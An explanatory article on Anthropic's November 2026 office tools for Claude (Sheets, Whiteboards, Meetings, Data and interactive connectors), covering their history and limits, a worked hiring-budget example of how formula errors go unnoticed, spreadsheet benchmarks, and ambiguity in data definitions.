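# Claude Sheets, Claude Whiteboards and Claude Meetings: Anthropic's office tools of November 2026

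## What Anthropic launched, and what Claude could already do

Anthropic, an American AI company, makes Claude, an AI assistant that people use in a browser, a desktop app or a phone app. In November 2026 it added three office tools to Claude. Claude Sheets is for spreadsheets, and Claude Whiteboards is for boards of notes and diagrams. Teams can work with Claude on the same spreadsheet or board. Claude Meetings lets Claude join a video call. The same week, as part of the launch, Anthropic also renamed its tool for company data and let other companies' full apps open inside Claude.

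| Product | What it does | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sheets | Spreadsheets that a team and Claude build and edit together | November 10, 2026 | Beta, all paid plans |
| Claude Whiteboards | Shared boards for laying out ideas and plans | November 10, 2026 | Beta, all paid plans |
| Claude Meetings | Claude joins a Google Meet call, takes notes, answers questions and starts documents | Shown November 10, opened November 12, 2026 | Beta, Team and Enterprise plans |
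| Claude Data | Answers questions about company databases and builds charts from them | November 10, 2026 | General availability (in beta since October as Claude Dashboards) |
| Interactive connectors | Open another company's app inside Claude | November 10, 2026 | Upgrade of a January 2026 feature |

A beta is a release that customers can use while the maker is still changing it. General availability means that the maker considers the release finished enough for ordinary use. Individuals can use Claude free or pay for Pro, Max or Ultra, while organisations buy Team or Enterprise. Enterprise has more controls for administrators, who decide which Claude features their colleagues can use. "Paid plans" means every plan except the free one.

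An artifact is a document, board, sheet, slide deck or other piece of work that Claude saves as an item people can edit, rather than as text in a chat reply. A connector lets Claude read from another app, such as a calendar or a sales database, and sometimes act in it. Connectors use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced for linking AI to other software. An interactive connector also opens the other app's own screen inside Claude. Meetings produces artifacts during a call and, with permission, looks things up through connectors.

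Sheets and Whiteboards both opened on November 10, the day Anthropic published its launch post, *Claude Whiteboards, Claude Sheets, and Claude Data* (2026). Sources differ on the status of Meetings. A second Anthropic post that day, *Working with Claude Sheets, Whiteboards, and Interactive Connectors* (2026), described it as "coming soon". Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic launches new suits of AI office productivity tools*, reported in Fortune that it was already in beta for Team and Enterprise customers, and a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Brings Claude To Google Meet To Tackle Tasks Live* (2026), described it as "launching in beta" for the same group. That evening, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans Claude Meetings to Produce Notes and Revise Work Files* (2026) compared the two versions and noted that Anthropic's post gave no date and named no meeting platform.

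Anthropic settled the matter two days later with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Meetings, now in beta* (2026). My best reading of the gap would be a guess, but the opening date is not in doubt, since the company's running list of product changes, Anthropic's *Release notes*, also has Meetings under November 12. Even that date marks the start of a gradual rollout, so some Team and Enterprise customers will have received the tool later. (The release notes are an odd guide to this launch in another way: as of mid-November they had no entry for Sheets or Whiteboards at all.)

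### The argument from programming

Anthropic presented the tools to hundreds of guests in San Francisco on November 10, the same day it began pitching its shares to investors. According to Forlini, Ami Vora, the chief product officer, said engineers could now hand entire tasks to AI, while the work of most other teams had largely stayed the same, apart from conveniences such as faster emails and meeting summaries. The new tools were supposed to give the rest of the office what programmers had enjoyed "for over a year".

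The comparison is with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for software engineers. An engineer describes what a program should do, Claude writes the code, and the engineer reviews it. In its overview post, Anthropic said this worked for programmers first because the background Claude needs for a programming task is already in the codebase, the project's source code. Other teams keep that information scattered across emails, apps and shared drives.

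If that is right, the obstacle outside programming has been access to material more than ability, and the parts of the November launch make sense together. Connectors fetch the scattered material, artifacts keep the results where Claude can keep reading them, and Meetings captures what people say but don't write down.

The diagnosis seems plausible but incomplete. Code also has the advantage that an engineer can run it and often find out within minutes whether it works. A hiring budget or an event plan has no such test, so somebody who knows the business has to read it, and better access to emails and drives does not remove that step.

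Anthropic's own research also provides some evidence against the claim that other office work had hardly changed. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company as its use of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision) spread. Code per person went up, but so did sales per sales representative and the number of contracts the company processed. When the researchers followed the same employees over time, output rose as people took up new AI tools.

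I don't think this counts much against Vora if the claim is about most teams at most companies. Few employers have shaped their work around AI as much as Anthropic has, and by August its interactive agents were logging about six hours for every hour its employees worked. The sales figure is also hard to interpret, because a company whose product is in high demand would probably see more sales per representative anyway. The study does establish that sales and contract work at one company had already moved before Sheets, Whiteboards or Meetings existed.

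Wilmers and colleagues also concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their Claude agents produced, and some had started building tools just to keep track of what the agents were doing. Software that makes it easier to start a document, a board and a set of notes during every call could well give them more to read. Forlini raised a similar worry, that companies might waste tokens (the units of text by which AI firms meter use) on material that nobody ever uses.

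### From downloadable files to shared documents

Claude had been making office files for fourteen months by the time of the launch. Anthropic announced this ability on September 9, 2025, in *Claude can now create and edit files* (2025). Claude had previously answered with text or with artifacts inside the app. It could now also produce Excel spreadsheets, PowerPoint decks, documents and PDFs.

Claude made these files by writing and running code in a private computer environment that Anthropic gave it. A user switched the feature on, uploaded data or described what they wanted, steered the work through chat, and downloaded the result or saved it to Google Drive. The spreadsheets could have several sheets and working formulas. The feature began as a preview on the Max, Team and Enterprise plans, reached Pro later that month, and became generally available on paid plans on October 21, 2025,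 with added controls on network access. Those controls mattered because Claude had internet access while it worked, and Anthropic had warned users at the outset that this could put their data at risk.

In the autumn of 2025 Claude could make a spreadsheet, but it had no connection to the file after handing it over. One solution was an add-in, a small program that runs inside another one. On November 24, 2025, Anthropic opened the beta of Claude for Excel, an add-in that let people work with Claude in the workbook itself, to all Max, Team and Enterprise users. Claude for PowerPoint followed on February 5, 2026. On the same day the Excel add-in gained pivot table editing (a pivot table groups and totals rows of data) and conditional formatting, which colours cells according to their values. From March 11 the two add-ins shared a single conversation, so Claude could draw on what had happened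 in the spreadsheet when it worked on a deck.

Anthropic released Cowork on January 12, 2026 to bring the abilities of Claude Code to work other than programming. It ran on the user's own computer inside a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated in software, and could reach local files and connected apps from there. At first only Max subscribers with a Mac could try it. Pro subscribers got access four days later, Anthropic added scheduled tasks on February 25, and Cowork became generally available on Mac and Windows on April 9. In July Anthropic began extending Cowork to the web and phones, running sessions on remote machines so that work continued after the user closed the laptop.

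Cowork is the part of this history that least fits Vora's picture. Anthropic designed it for handing over whole tasks, and it was ten months old when Vora spoke. The November launch can be read as Anthropic's admission that Cowork alone wasn't enough, perhaps because it began as a tool for one person at one computer and most office work isn't done that way.

Anthropic was also connecting Claude to the apps colleagues already used to work together. It launched the first interactive connectors on January 26, announcing them in *Your favorite work tools are now interactive connectors inside Claude* (2026). They let a user update a project timeline in Asana, edit a Slack message before sending it, or draw a diagram in Figma without leaving the conversation with Claude. Claude Tag followed on June 23 for Team and Enterprise customers, who could mention Claude in a Slack conversation and give it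 a task to do while they did something else. On July 7, Anthropic added write access to the Microsoft 365 connector, which previously could only read. Once administrators had allowed it, Claude could send email, manage calendar events, and create and update files in Microsoft's online storage.

Anthropic then launched Claude Docs and Claude Slides on September 16, 2026. A user could ask for a document or a deck in any conversation and edit it directly or with Claude's help. Both were available on every plan, including the free one, though they were still in beta on Enterprise. On the same day, Anthropic began to merge Cowork with ordinary chat, starting with Pro and Max subscribers, so that people no longer had to pick a mode before asking for a report or a spreadsheet. Claude Dashboards went into beta in October.

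### What November changed

With the file creation feature of 2025, a manager who needed a hiring budget could ask Claude for one, download it as an Excel file and email it to colleagues, who might then change the salaries and start dates in their own copies. Claude couldn't see those changes, so to ask about the budget a week later, the manager had to find the right version and upload it again. Anthropic acknowledged in the launch post that people often had to move the output to another program, where Claude had no live access to follow what happened next.

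In Sheets, the budget stays in Claude as an artifact. The manager shares it, and colleagues and Claude work on the same copy. Whiteboards works the same way for a brainstorm or a timeline. Because Claude keeps the context from one artifact to the next, a team can turn a board into a spreadsheet and the spreadsheet into a dashboard without explaining the project again. With Meetings, work can start even earlier, during the call itself. In Anthropic's example, a team planning a customer event asks Claude for a document, and people on the invitation edit the plan while the others keep talking.

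The launch post slightly overstates how much changed, though. Claude for Excel had been working inside live spreadsheets for a year, and the Microsoft 365 connector had been able to update stored files since July. In September Anthropic had introduced Claude Docs for teams to write "living documents" with Claude, which is the same idea applied to prose. Anthropic also counted Claude Data among the new artifact types, but it was October's Dashboards under another name. The new parts in November were a shared place for tables and boards, and video calls in which Claude starts the work.

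Users can still export their work. Anthropic described the functions of Sheets as simple for now, and suggested that anyone who needs all of Excel use Claude for Excel or download the sheet in Excel's format or as CSV, a plain-text format for tables. Boards can also be exported to whiteboard programs such as Miro and Lucid. A team that downloads its budget has to pass copies around again, so the benefit of Sheets depends largely on how much people can do in it before they need another program.

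## How Claude Sheets builds and edits a spreadsheet

The user describes the spreadsheet they want in ordinary words. Anthropic gives a campaign tracker and a hiring budget as examples and says one prompt is often enough. Claude then produces a spreadsheet with tabs, formulas, formatting and drop-downs that limit a cell to set choices, such as "open" and "filled". It can also add charts, according to *Claude Takes on Google Workspace With Sheets and Whiteboards* (Quintet, 2026).

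Suppose a company plans to hire four people this year. (The company and its figures are fictional.) A manager gives Claude the salaries and the number of months each person will work, and asks it to add 20% for benefits. A sensible result would look like this, with the hires in rows 2 to 5 and the total in row 6:

| Row | A: Hire | B: Yearly salary | C: Months this year | D: Cost this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
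| 2 | Engineer | $120,000 | 9 | $90,000 |
| 3 | Designer | $96,000 | 6 | $48,000 |
| 4 | Analyst | $84,000 | 6 | $42,000 |
| 5 | Assistant | $60,000 | 3 | $15,000 |
| 6 | Total with benefits | | | $234,000 |

Every figure in column D comes from a formula. The engineer's is `=B2*C2/12`, the yearly salary times the months worked, divided by twelve. The four costs come to $195,000. The formula in the total cell, `=SUM(D2:D5)*1.2`, sums the range `D2:D5`, meaning all the cells from D2 to D5, and adds 20%.

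Even with a request this specific, Claude has to decide how to calculate benefits. They could be 20% of what the company pays each person this year, as here, or 20% of the full yearly salary if, say, the insurer bills for the whole year at once, which gives $267,000. Neither formula has an error, and only the manager knows which one the company needs. If the prompt is just "make me a hiring budget", Claude also has to choose the benefits rate.

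The manager can then ask for changes in chat or type into the cells. Claude makes its edits in the cells and outlines each new one, so people can see what it has changed. Colleagues can leave comments and work in the same sheet, but only on the web or in the desktop app. On a phone they get basic read-only access, according to Quintet, which cites Anthropic's help documentation.

If Sheets follows the general rule for artifacts, colleagues can't see the sheet until the manager shares it. That rule comes from Anthropic's September 2026 help page *What are artifacts and how do I use them?*, which predates Sheets, so some details may differ. The page also describes how a user can edit an earlier message to get a second version of the chat with its own artifacts. A manager could use this to compare a budget in which everybody starts in April with one in which they start in July, without overwriting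 the first.

### What Sheets lacks, and where to go instead

Anthropic has said that it is adding to the simple functions Sheets had at launch, but its launch post didn't say how many there were. Quintet reports that a sheet can have up to 100,000 cells and use 144 functions, which are built-in operations, such as SUM, used in formulas. It also reports that Sheets has no pivot tables, protected ranges, sorting by several columns or live data from connected apps. Dynamic Business' *Claude Sheets, Whiteboards and Data for collaboration* also gives a figure of about 144 functions, and says Sheets lacks macros (small programs that automate steps in a spreadsheet) and filter views too. The two outlets probably drew on the same Anthropic help page, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Sheets is in beta, so these details could also change from week to week.

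None of the size limits matter for the hiring budget, which takes up about 30 cells and needs one function. They can matter for a list of transactions. A shop that records 200 orders a day, with ten columns for each order, would fill 100,000 cells in 50 days. Excel allows more than a million rows on a single tab and has roughly 500 functions.

Some of the missing features matter even for a small sheet, though. A protected range is a block of cells that only certain people can edit, and companies use it to stop colleagues from typing over a formula by accident. Sheets is a tool for several people and an AI to edit the same cells at the same time, which is when such protection would be most useful. The lack of live data means that if the HR department changes the designer's salary in its own system, the budget keeps the old figure until somebody updates it. (Claude Data does connect to company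 databases.)

Claude for Excel is a more complete alternative to Claude Sheets because it is an add-in, so users also have Excel's own features. According to Anthropic's release notes, it can work with charts and pivot tables. It runs in Excel on the web, Windows, Mac and iPad, and Anthropic lists ordinary workbooks (.xlsx) and workbooks with macros (.xlsm) as supported formats.

Several of its features help users keep track of a complicated model. Anthropic's help page for the add-in describes answers with "cell-level citations", so a user who asks why a total went up can see which cells the answer refers to. Claude can also change an assumption, such as the benefits rate, while preserving the formulas that depend on it, and look for the cause of an error. With session logging switched on, it records its actions in a "Claude Log" tab, and Anthropic says it warns users before overwriting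 existing data. Anthropic also says analysts can bring in outside figures through connectors to financial data companies, including S&P Global and LSEG. The add-in did not save the chat between sessions, at least in the spring of 2026, but the log tab partly makes up for that because it stays in the workbook.

For people who prefer Google's spreadsheets, Quintet mentions a Claude add-on for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides. The add-on edits Google's files rather than keeping the work in Claude.

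Whether to use Claude Sheets depends mostly on whether a team already has a spreadsheet elsewhere. A finance team with an old workbook full of macros has little reason to move it, and would lose the macros if it did. A team starting from scratch that wants a shared table by the end of a meeting may never reach Claude Sheets' limits.

Anthropic also names Airtable, Asana, monday.com and Smartsheet as partner tools where people can continue their work, but doesn't say when to use each. Asana and monday.com are for managing projects, so they would suit a hiring plan once it has become a list of interviews with owners and deadlines. Airtable is a database that looks like a spreadsheet, and would suit a campaign tracker whose records refer to each other. Smartsheet, a grid made for tracking projects, is somewhere in between.

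Of the two export formats, .xlsx can hold several tabs with their formulas and formatting, while CSV holds one table of plain values. A colleague who receives the hiring budget as a CSV sees 234,000 in the last row but can't tell how the sheet calculated it. CSV is fine for loading a list into another program, but a poor choice for anything somebody still has to check.

Quintet reports that Sheets can import existing Excel and Google Sheets files, but moving out may be harder. Vonk (2026), in *Claude gets Sheets, Whiteboards and Data*, warns that after six months of use a team's history, comments and shared links are in Claude, and an exported file doesn't include them. This is a reasonable worry about any online office program, including Google's. The warning also implies that Sheets keeps past versions, which would be important for undoing a bad edit. But Vonk worked from Anthropic's announcements,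 and Anthropic's launch description of Sheets mentions only the outlined edits, not restoring an earlier version. A team that plans to rely on version history should first test it on a sheet it doesn't need.

### Would outlined edits reveal a missing row?

Suppose the fictional manager had planned only the first three hires, and asked Claude to add the assistant a week later. The total formula was `=SUM(D2:D4)*1.2`, which gave $216,000. Claude puts the assistant in a new row just above the total and fills in the salary, the months and the cost. If the formula's range stays at `D2:D4`, the total stays at $216,000 when it should be $234,000. The budget is then short by $18,000, which is the assistant's $15,000 plus 20%.

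This is an easy mistake to make in any spreadsheet. Spreadsheet programs normally expand a range when someone inserts a row in the middle of it, but they don't do so reliably when the new row goes just below the last one. Claude may well know this and correct the formula, and nothing published suggests that it makes this mistake often. The concern here is whether the manager would notice if it did.

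Outlines would probably not help. They would appear around the assistant's row, which is correct. The total is wrong, but its cell would have no outline because Claude never edited it. A very attentive manager might wonder why the total has no outline after a new hire, but a correct sheet could have the same outlines. If the range had expanded automatically, the total would have risen to $234,000 without Claude editing the formula.

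The manager is no better off if Claude builds the whole budget in one go and gets the range wrong from the start. Every cell is then new, so outlining them all wouldn't help the manager see which one to distrust.

The outlines are still useful because they show which cells Claude has edited. If Claude had changed the designer's salary while adding the assistant, the manager would see an outline in row 3 at once. Without it, the manager would have to compare every cell with last week's version. In a large sheet that colleagues share, unwanted edits like this are probably the more common worry.

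The missing row also wouldn't trigger an error message, because a sum over three rows is a valid formula even though the manager wanted four. The artifacts help page describes a "Try fixing with Claude" button that appears next to errors, so the button wouldn't appear here.

How likely a person is to catch a mistake depends a lot on what it does to the total:

| Mistake in the hiring budget | Total |
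|---|---|
| None | $234,000 |
| Leaves out the last row | $216,000 |
| Leaves out benefits | $195,000 |
| Charges a full year's pay for everyone | $432,000 |
| Has the total typed in as a number, with no formula | $234,000 |

Most managers would question $432,000. The missing row makes the total less than 8% too low, so someone who only roughly remembers the salaries might not notice. The typed-in number is in a way the worst of these errors, because it is correct when entered and becomes wrong later. If the benefits rate rises to 25%, the total should become $243,750, but it will stay at $234,000.

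The manager could catch the missing row in under a minute by clicking on the total and reading the range in its formula, or by changing the assistant's salary to something absurd, such as $600,000, and seeing whether the total changes. If it doesn't, the assistant's salary isn't included. The second check also catches the typed-in number and requires no knowledge of formulas.

Asking Claude to check its own work may also help, but the result is weaker evidence. Claude could add a second total as a cross-check but use the same wrong range in both, and the two totals would then agree. It's better to ask Claude which hires the total includes and compare the answer with the list.

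Some of this depends on building the sheet well. Craig Stirk, a consultant who tried Claude for Excel for the accountancy body ICAEW, concluded that following ICAEW's principles for good spreadsheets materially improved the results. One of those principles is to keep figures that might change out of formulas. The `1.2` in the total formula above breaks that principle, and the benefits rate should have its own labelled cell. Another is to build in checks from the outset. Stirk was reporting early impressions of a different Claude product and did not measure an error rate, but users can easily apply the same advice to Sheets by including it in the prompt.

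Even experts can write a formula whose range stops short. In 2010, the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published an influential paper linking high government debt to low growth. For *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?*, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) examined the original spreadsheet and found that an average covered rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, which left out five countries. The error had a fairly small effect, about 0.3 percentage points of growth, and most of the 2010 paper's problems came from other choices about which data to include and how to weight them. But the error went unnoticed in public for three years, and came out only because somebody opened the file and read the formula.

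### How accurate AI-built spreadsheets are

No published test covers Claude Sheets, and Anthropic gave no accuracy figure for it at launch. The closest evidence comes from tests of AI models and of other spreadsheet tools.

The best-known test made for spreadsheets is *SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has 912 questions that people asked on Excel forums, along with the kind of messy files they were working on. The AI has to change the file so that it does what the person wanted. Each question comes with about three versions of the file on average, each with different data. A program compares the resulting cells with the right answers, and under the stricter of two scoring rules the AI has to get every version right.

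Using several versions is a clever design because an answer that is right only for the original numbers fails, just as it would if the assistant's salary were changed to $600,000. A typed-in total would fail, and so would a sum that leaves out a row.

The first models tested solved about a fifth of the questions or fewer, compared with 71% for people. Scores then rose quickly. In July 2025 OpenAI reported 45.5% for its ChatGPT agent in *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, and in September 2025 Chauhan reported 57.2% for the new Agent Mode in Excel in the Microsoft post *Vibe working*. Some of the original questions were unclear or had doubtful answers, so a later version, SpreadsheetBench Verified, has 400 questions that people have checked. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

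These figures are too old to show how good Claude is now. The release notes list six new versions of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's main lines of models, between November 2025 and September 2026. The best systems have probably reached the human score of 71% by now. That score is low, probably as much because of unclear questions as human mistakes.

SpreadsheetBench also covers less than the manager in the example needs. The forum questions mostly ask for a specific change to an existing file, so the model doesn't have to decide what a hiring budget should contain or whether benefits apply to the full salary. A program checks only the cells that matter for the answer, so a sheet can get full marks even if no colleague could follow it. The test doesn't include follow-up requests, such as adding a row a week later.

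GDPval, a test by OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), is closer to ordinary office work. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their real work and produced the results themselves. Some of the results are spreadsheets, and others are reports, slide decks or designs. Other professionals from the same occupation then compare the AI's version with the human one, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie.

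In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2 that December and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. By this measure, AI went from roughly even with professionals to clearly ahead in half a year, and several newer models have come out since.

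However, a high GDPval score doesn't mean that the numbers are right. Graders choose the better of two pieces of work, so a polished spreadsheet whose total misses a row could beat a correct but ugly one if the grader doesn't check the total. Professionals presumably check more carefully than that on average, but the score doesn't measure how often they missed something. The tasks also give the AI everything it needs at the outset, while a manager at a real company might forget to mention that the assistant starts in October.

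OpenAI's third test covers only building spreadsheets. Its tasks are the kind of modelling a junior analyst at an investment bank might do, such as projecting a company's accounts. GPT-5.2 averaged 68.4% and GPT-5.4 averaged 87.3%. Of the three tests, this is probably the closest to building a budget from a prompt and also the hardest to interpret, because it is internal and outsiders can't inspect the tasks or the scoring. An average of 87% could mean that nearly every spreadsheet was mostly right, or that most were perfect and a few were useless.

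None of these scores applies directly to Claude Sheets. An AI taking these tests can usually write code to work on the file and use any Excel function. In Sheets, Claude has 144 functions and no pivot tables, so it may have to solve the same problem in a more roundabout way. But the sheets people ask for there are probably simpler than an investment bank's.

People rarely make perfect spreadsheets, so it would also be unfair to hold Claude to that standard. Panko compiled the field audits of spreadsheets in *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* (revised in 2008). In the more recent ones, auditors found errors in 88% of 113 spreadsheets that organisations were using. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009) examined 50 such spreadsheets in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* and found errors in roughly 1% to 2% of the cells with formulas, depending on what counts as an error.

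The two findings are consistent, because even careful people's small error rates add up over many formulas. If each formula has a 1% chance of being wrong, and mistakes are independent, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. At 2% per formula, the chance is 87%. The hiring budget has only five formulas, so its chance is 5% to 10%. These figures are rough, since real mistakes aren't independent when people copy a wrong formula down a whole column.

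They also show why AI and human error rates are hard to compare. An AI that fails 20% of the tasks in a test might have made only one mistake in each failed file, so its error rate per cell could be far lower. By the same standard, most of the spreadsheets in Panko's audits would have failed too. A fair comparison would have people and Claude build the same budgets and auditors check both sets cell by cell. Without that comparison, it seems likely that current AI makes fewer slips than a hurried manager on a small, clearly specified sheet, but there isn't good evidence either way for large ones.

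Errors in AI-built sheets may also be harder to find, even if there are fewer of them. Someone who builds a budget by hand looks at each formula at least once, but a manager who asks Claude for one has to find any mistakes by inspecting the finished sheet, which people are not very good at. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Panko gave students a spreadsheet with planted errors to check cell by cell. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. They then met in groups of three, which found 83%.

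Those were students in an experiment who knew there was something to find. A colleague who opens a shared sheet to check one start date is less likely to notice that the total leaves out the last row. Sharing lets three people inspect the same copy, and Panko's result suggests that this is worth doing for a budget that somebody will act on. It only helps if each of them reads the formulas instead of assuming someone else has.

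## Whiteboards, company data and apps that open inside Claude

Claude Whiteboards is for an earlier stage of work than a spreadsheet, when a team has plans and complaints but few figures. Much of what Claude adds to a board is interpretation, which is harder for a colleague to check than a spreadsheet's formulas.

A user can ask for a board in any chat or start from a template. Anthropic describes someone explaining a half-formed plan aloud and Claude arranging the tasks along a timeline, with dates and owners (the people responsible for each task). Suppose a manager says that a new website should go live in mid-March, that Priya is writing the text, and that testing takes two weeks once the text is ready. Claude might put the launch on March 15 and Priya's deadline on March 1. The manager gave neither date, so Claude would have to choose a day in mid-March and count back two weeks. It would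 also have to pick an owner for the testing or leave that blank.

Somebody has to correct the dates, but they are useful even if they are slightly wrong, because a vague plan can hide that the text has to be ready by the start of March.

People can also type notes onto the board. Anthropic's launch post doesn't mention sketches, so a team that draws boxes and arrows by hand should test whether Claude can understand them.

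Like other artifacts, a board is private until its creator shares it. Colleagues and Claude can then edit it together in real time. Claude can also build a board during a video call. On a crowded board, a user can drag a box around one area and ask Claude about the notes inside it. Anthropic describes this as a way to focus, but Claude may still consider what is outside the box.

### Sorting the notes from a review meeting

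Anthropic's main example is a "retro" (retrospective), in which a team reviews a project and discusses what to change. Everyone adds notes to the board, and Claude groups the notes by theme and drafts action items for each person.

Suppose a fictional team launched its website a week late and wrote five notes. There are at least two reasonable ways to group them:

| Note | Grouped by topic | Grouped by cause |
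|---|---|---|
| "The designs came two days late" | Deadlines | Changes to the brief |
| "We had one day for testing" | Deadlines | Changes to the brief |
| "The client changed the brief twice" | Client | Changes to the brief |
| "I heard about the new date from the client" | Client | News not passed on |
| "Nobody told the testers about the new date" | Communication | News not passed on |

The choice affects who gets the work. If late designs are a deadline problem, the obvious action item is for the designer to deliver on time. But if they were late because the client kept changing the brief, the account manager should agree on a cut-off date for changes. People in the meeting may know that the late designs are connected to the brief, but none of the notes says so, and Claude would have to guess or ask.

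Deciding who owns a task is a similar problem. Someone should have told the testers about the new date, but the note doesn't name that person. Claude could assign the task to the project manager, which is probably right in most companies, or to whoever wrote the note, which would soon discourage people from writing notes. When someone says "I can look into that" aloud, they may be offering to do the job or politely ending the discussion.

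Two careful people would sort the same notes differently, so a benchmark wouldn't settle how good Claude is at this. It seems better for the team to ask for groups first, move any misplaced notes, and only then ask for action items, with the owner left blank unless somebody has accepted the task. The box is useful for grouping, but a user who draws it around the two deadline notes and asks for the cause has left out the note that explains it.

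### Where a finished board can go

Claude can turn the board into a document or a slide deck. Unlike a board, both have an order, so Claude has to decide what comes first and what to leave out. A reader who missed the meeting will probably assume the first problem in the document is the most important, even if the team didn't think so.

A team can also continue in Lucid, Miro or Vani by Zoho, three whiteboard and diagram programs whose makers are partners of Anthropic here and also competitors. Each has a connector, with somewhat different uses:

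- In Miro, Claude can read the items on a board, add diagrams and tables, and reply to comments, according to the list of actions Anthropic publishes.
- For Lucid, Anthropic lists mind maps, organisation charts and several types of technical diagram.
- Anthropic's *Vani by Zoho* lists flowcharts, mind maps, tables and Kanban boards, which sort tasks into columns such as "to do" and "done".

Claude can read a Miro board through the connector, so it can still have access to work that a team moves there, whereas it loses access to the work when someone downloads a spreadsheet. The team may still end up with two boards and should agree on which one to keep up to date.

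### Claude Data and the meaning of "active customer"

A retro board collects what people remember about a project. To find out whether customers actually stopped using the website, the team needs the company's records. It can use Claude Data to ask questions about them.

It first appeared on October 8 as Claude Dashboards, in Anthropic's *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude* (2026). It connects to data warehouses, databases where companies gather records from many systems for analysis. KIberblick's *Claude Dashboards und Motion* (2026), an article from a German site for IT professionals, lists Amazon Redshift, BigQuery, ClickHouse, Databricks and Snowflake as sources. Claude can also use apps such as Salesforce, where sales teams keep customer records.

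A user might ask how many active customers the company had each month. Claude writes a query (an instruction telling the database what to fetch or count), runs it, and builds a dashboard that stays current as the data changes. Anthropic says each chart shows its query and when it was last refreshed. This makes the chart easier to check, at least for people who can read a query.

The difficulty is that "active customer" can mean different things. Take a fictional software company with five customers:

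| Customer | Paying in September | Paying in October | Logged in during September | Logged in during October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Birch | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cedar | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Elm | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fir (free trial) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | **3** | **4** | **4** | **2** |

The sales manager thinks of an active customer as one that pays, and the product manager as one that logs in. In simplified form, their queries differ only in the condition at the end:

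`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers WHERE paying = true`

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers WHERE logins > 0`

The sales manager's chart rises from three to four, while the product manager's falls from four to two. Only Ash is in both October counts. Both charts correctly answer the questions the managers asked, so checking Claude's arithmetic wouldn't resolve the conflict. If the managers ask only for "active customers", Claude has to choose a definition, and it may choose a different one each time.

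Certified queries, which are still in beta, let the company make this choice once. Its data team certifies the query that everyone should use, and Anthropic puts a "certified" badge on charts that use it. If the data team decides that active customers are those who pay, both managers can use the chart that rises from three to four.

But the badge only means that the data team has approved the definition. Birch and Cedar still pay but no longer log in, so they may well cancel soon, and the certified chart doesn't show that risk. It would probably be better to certify both queries under different names, such as "paying customers" and "monthly users", and stop using the ambiguous term. Certification doesn't correct bad records either, so if Elm is in the database twice, the certified total for October is five.

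In a June 2026 article about its own data team, Anthropic warned that just giving Claude access to a data warehouse can create "a false sense of precision", because it separates people from the documentation and expertise that used to help them find the right data. Anthropic also reported that Claude handles 95% of the company's business data queries, with about 95% accuracy overall.

That's probably good enough for quick questions, but less so for a whole dashboard, because small error rates add up across charts as they do across formulas. If each chart had a 5% chance of being wrong, a dashboard with ten charts would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one error. Companies that have put less work into their definitions than Anthropic might not reach 95%.

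Claude can also use the data to draft written "data stories", short narrated videos and letters. A story about the fictional company might begin "Our customer base grew by a third in October". This is true of paying customers, but readers would not learn that the number of customers using the product had halved. Vonk argues that a wrong number is more persuasive when a confident voice explains it than when it appears in a spreadsheet. Vonk cites no evidence for this, but it seems plausible, partly because few viewers will pause a video to check which customers the narrator means. Anthropic intends people to revise these drafts before sharing them, and in this case they should check the definition of "customer" before editing the wording.

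Live sharing, also in beta, lets colleagues see a dashboard's results without access to the database behind it. This helps a manager who needs one chart but has no database account. Vonk points out that the database's permissions are then no longer the only control on who sees the numbers. For example, sharing a chart of salaries by department could reveal one person's pay if a department has only one employee.

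### How connectors work, and how many there are

Claude uses most outside apps through connectors. Each connector gives Claude a set of actions, which developers call tools. The connector for Linear, an app software teams use to track bugs, includes an action for creating an "issue", an entry that describes a problem. In Anthropic's example, a user who has connected a Linear account asks Claude to "Create a new issue for the login bug". Claude picks the matching action, fills in the details and sends the request, and Linear creates the issue in the team's workspace.

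Each connector has a page in Anthropic's directory that lists what it can read and change. Anthropic says Claude can bring a connected app into a conversation when it fits the request, so users don't have to name the app every time.

Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026), published on November 24, announced a public beta in which developers can supply skills, which are sets of written instructions for a type of task, alongside their connectors' tools. For example, the maker of a bug tracker could use a skill to explain what a good issue contains, so that Claude includes enough detail when it writes one.

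Forlini reported that over 9,000 apps were available as connectors. Anthropic, however, says its marketplace lists more than 9,000 "connectors and plugins, including community-built ones". A plugin is a package that can combine connectors with skills, and one app can have several entries, so the number of different apps is probably lower. Anthropic's post lists Forlini's two examples, Salesforce and Workday, as plugins in beta.

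The total is also a poor guide to how many of these a company would want to use. Anthropic warns on its connector pages that it doesn't control which tools developers offer and can't verify that the tools will work as intended or stay the same.

### Working in another company's app

Anthropic's *Use interactive connectors in Claude* describes three ways an interactive connector can show another app's screen. A small card in the conversation suits quick jobs such as approving a message. A side panel, which isn't available on phones yet, keeps the app open beside the chat. A full-screen view gives the app more room and includes a box for asking Claude questions.

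The November upgrade lets partners put their full apps inside Claude, where earlier versions mostly showed parts of them in the chat. KIberblick's *Claude arbeitet jetzt direkt in Asana und Canva* (2026) lists the launch partners as Asana, Canva, Carta, Dropbox, monday.com, Smartsheet, Vercel and Webflow. Anthropic also gave examples from Adobe, Atlassian, Box, HubSpot and Notion. In Notion and in Confluence, Atlassian's program for shared documents, users get the full editor under their own account. These are far fewer than 9,000, but they include some of the most common office apps.

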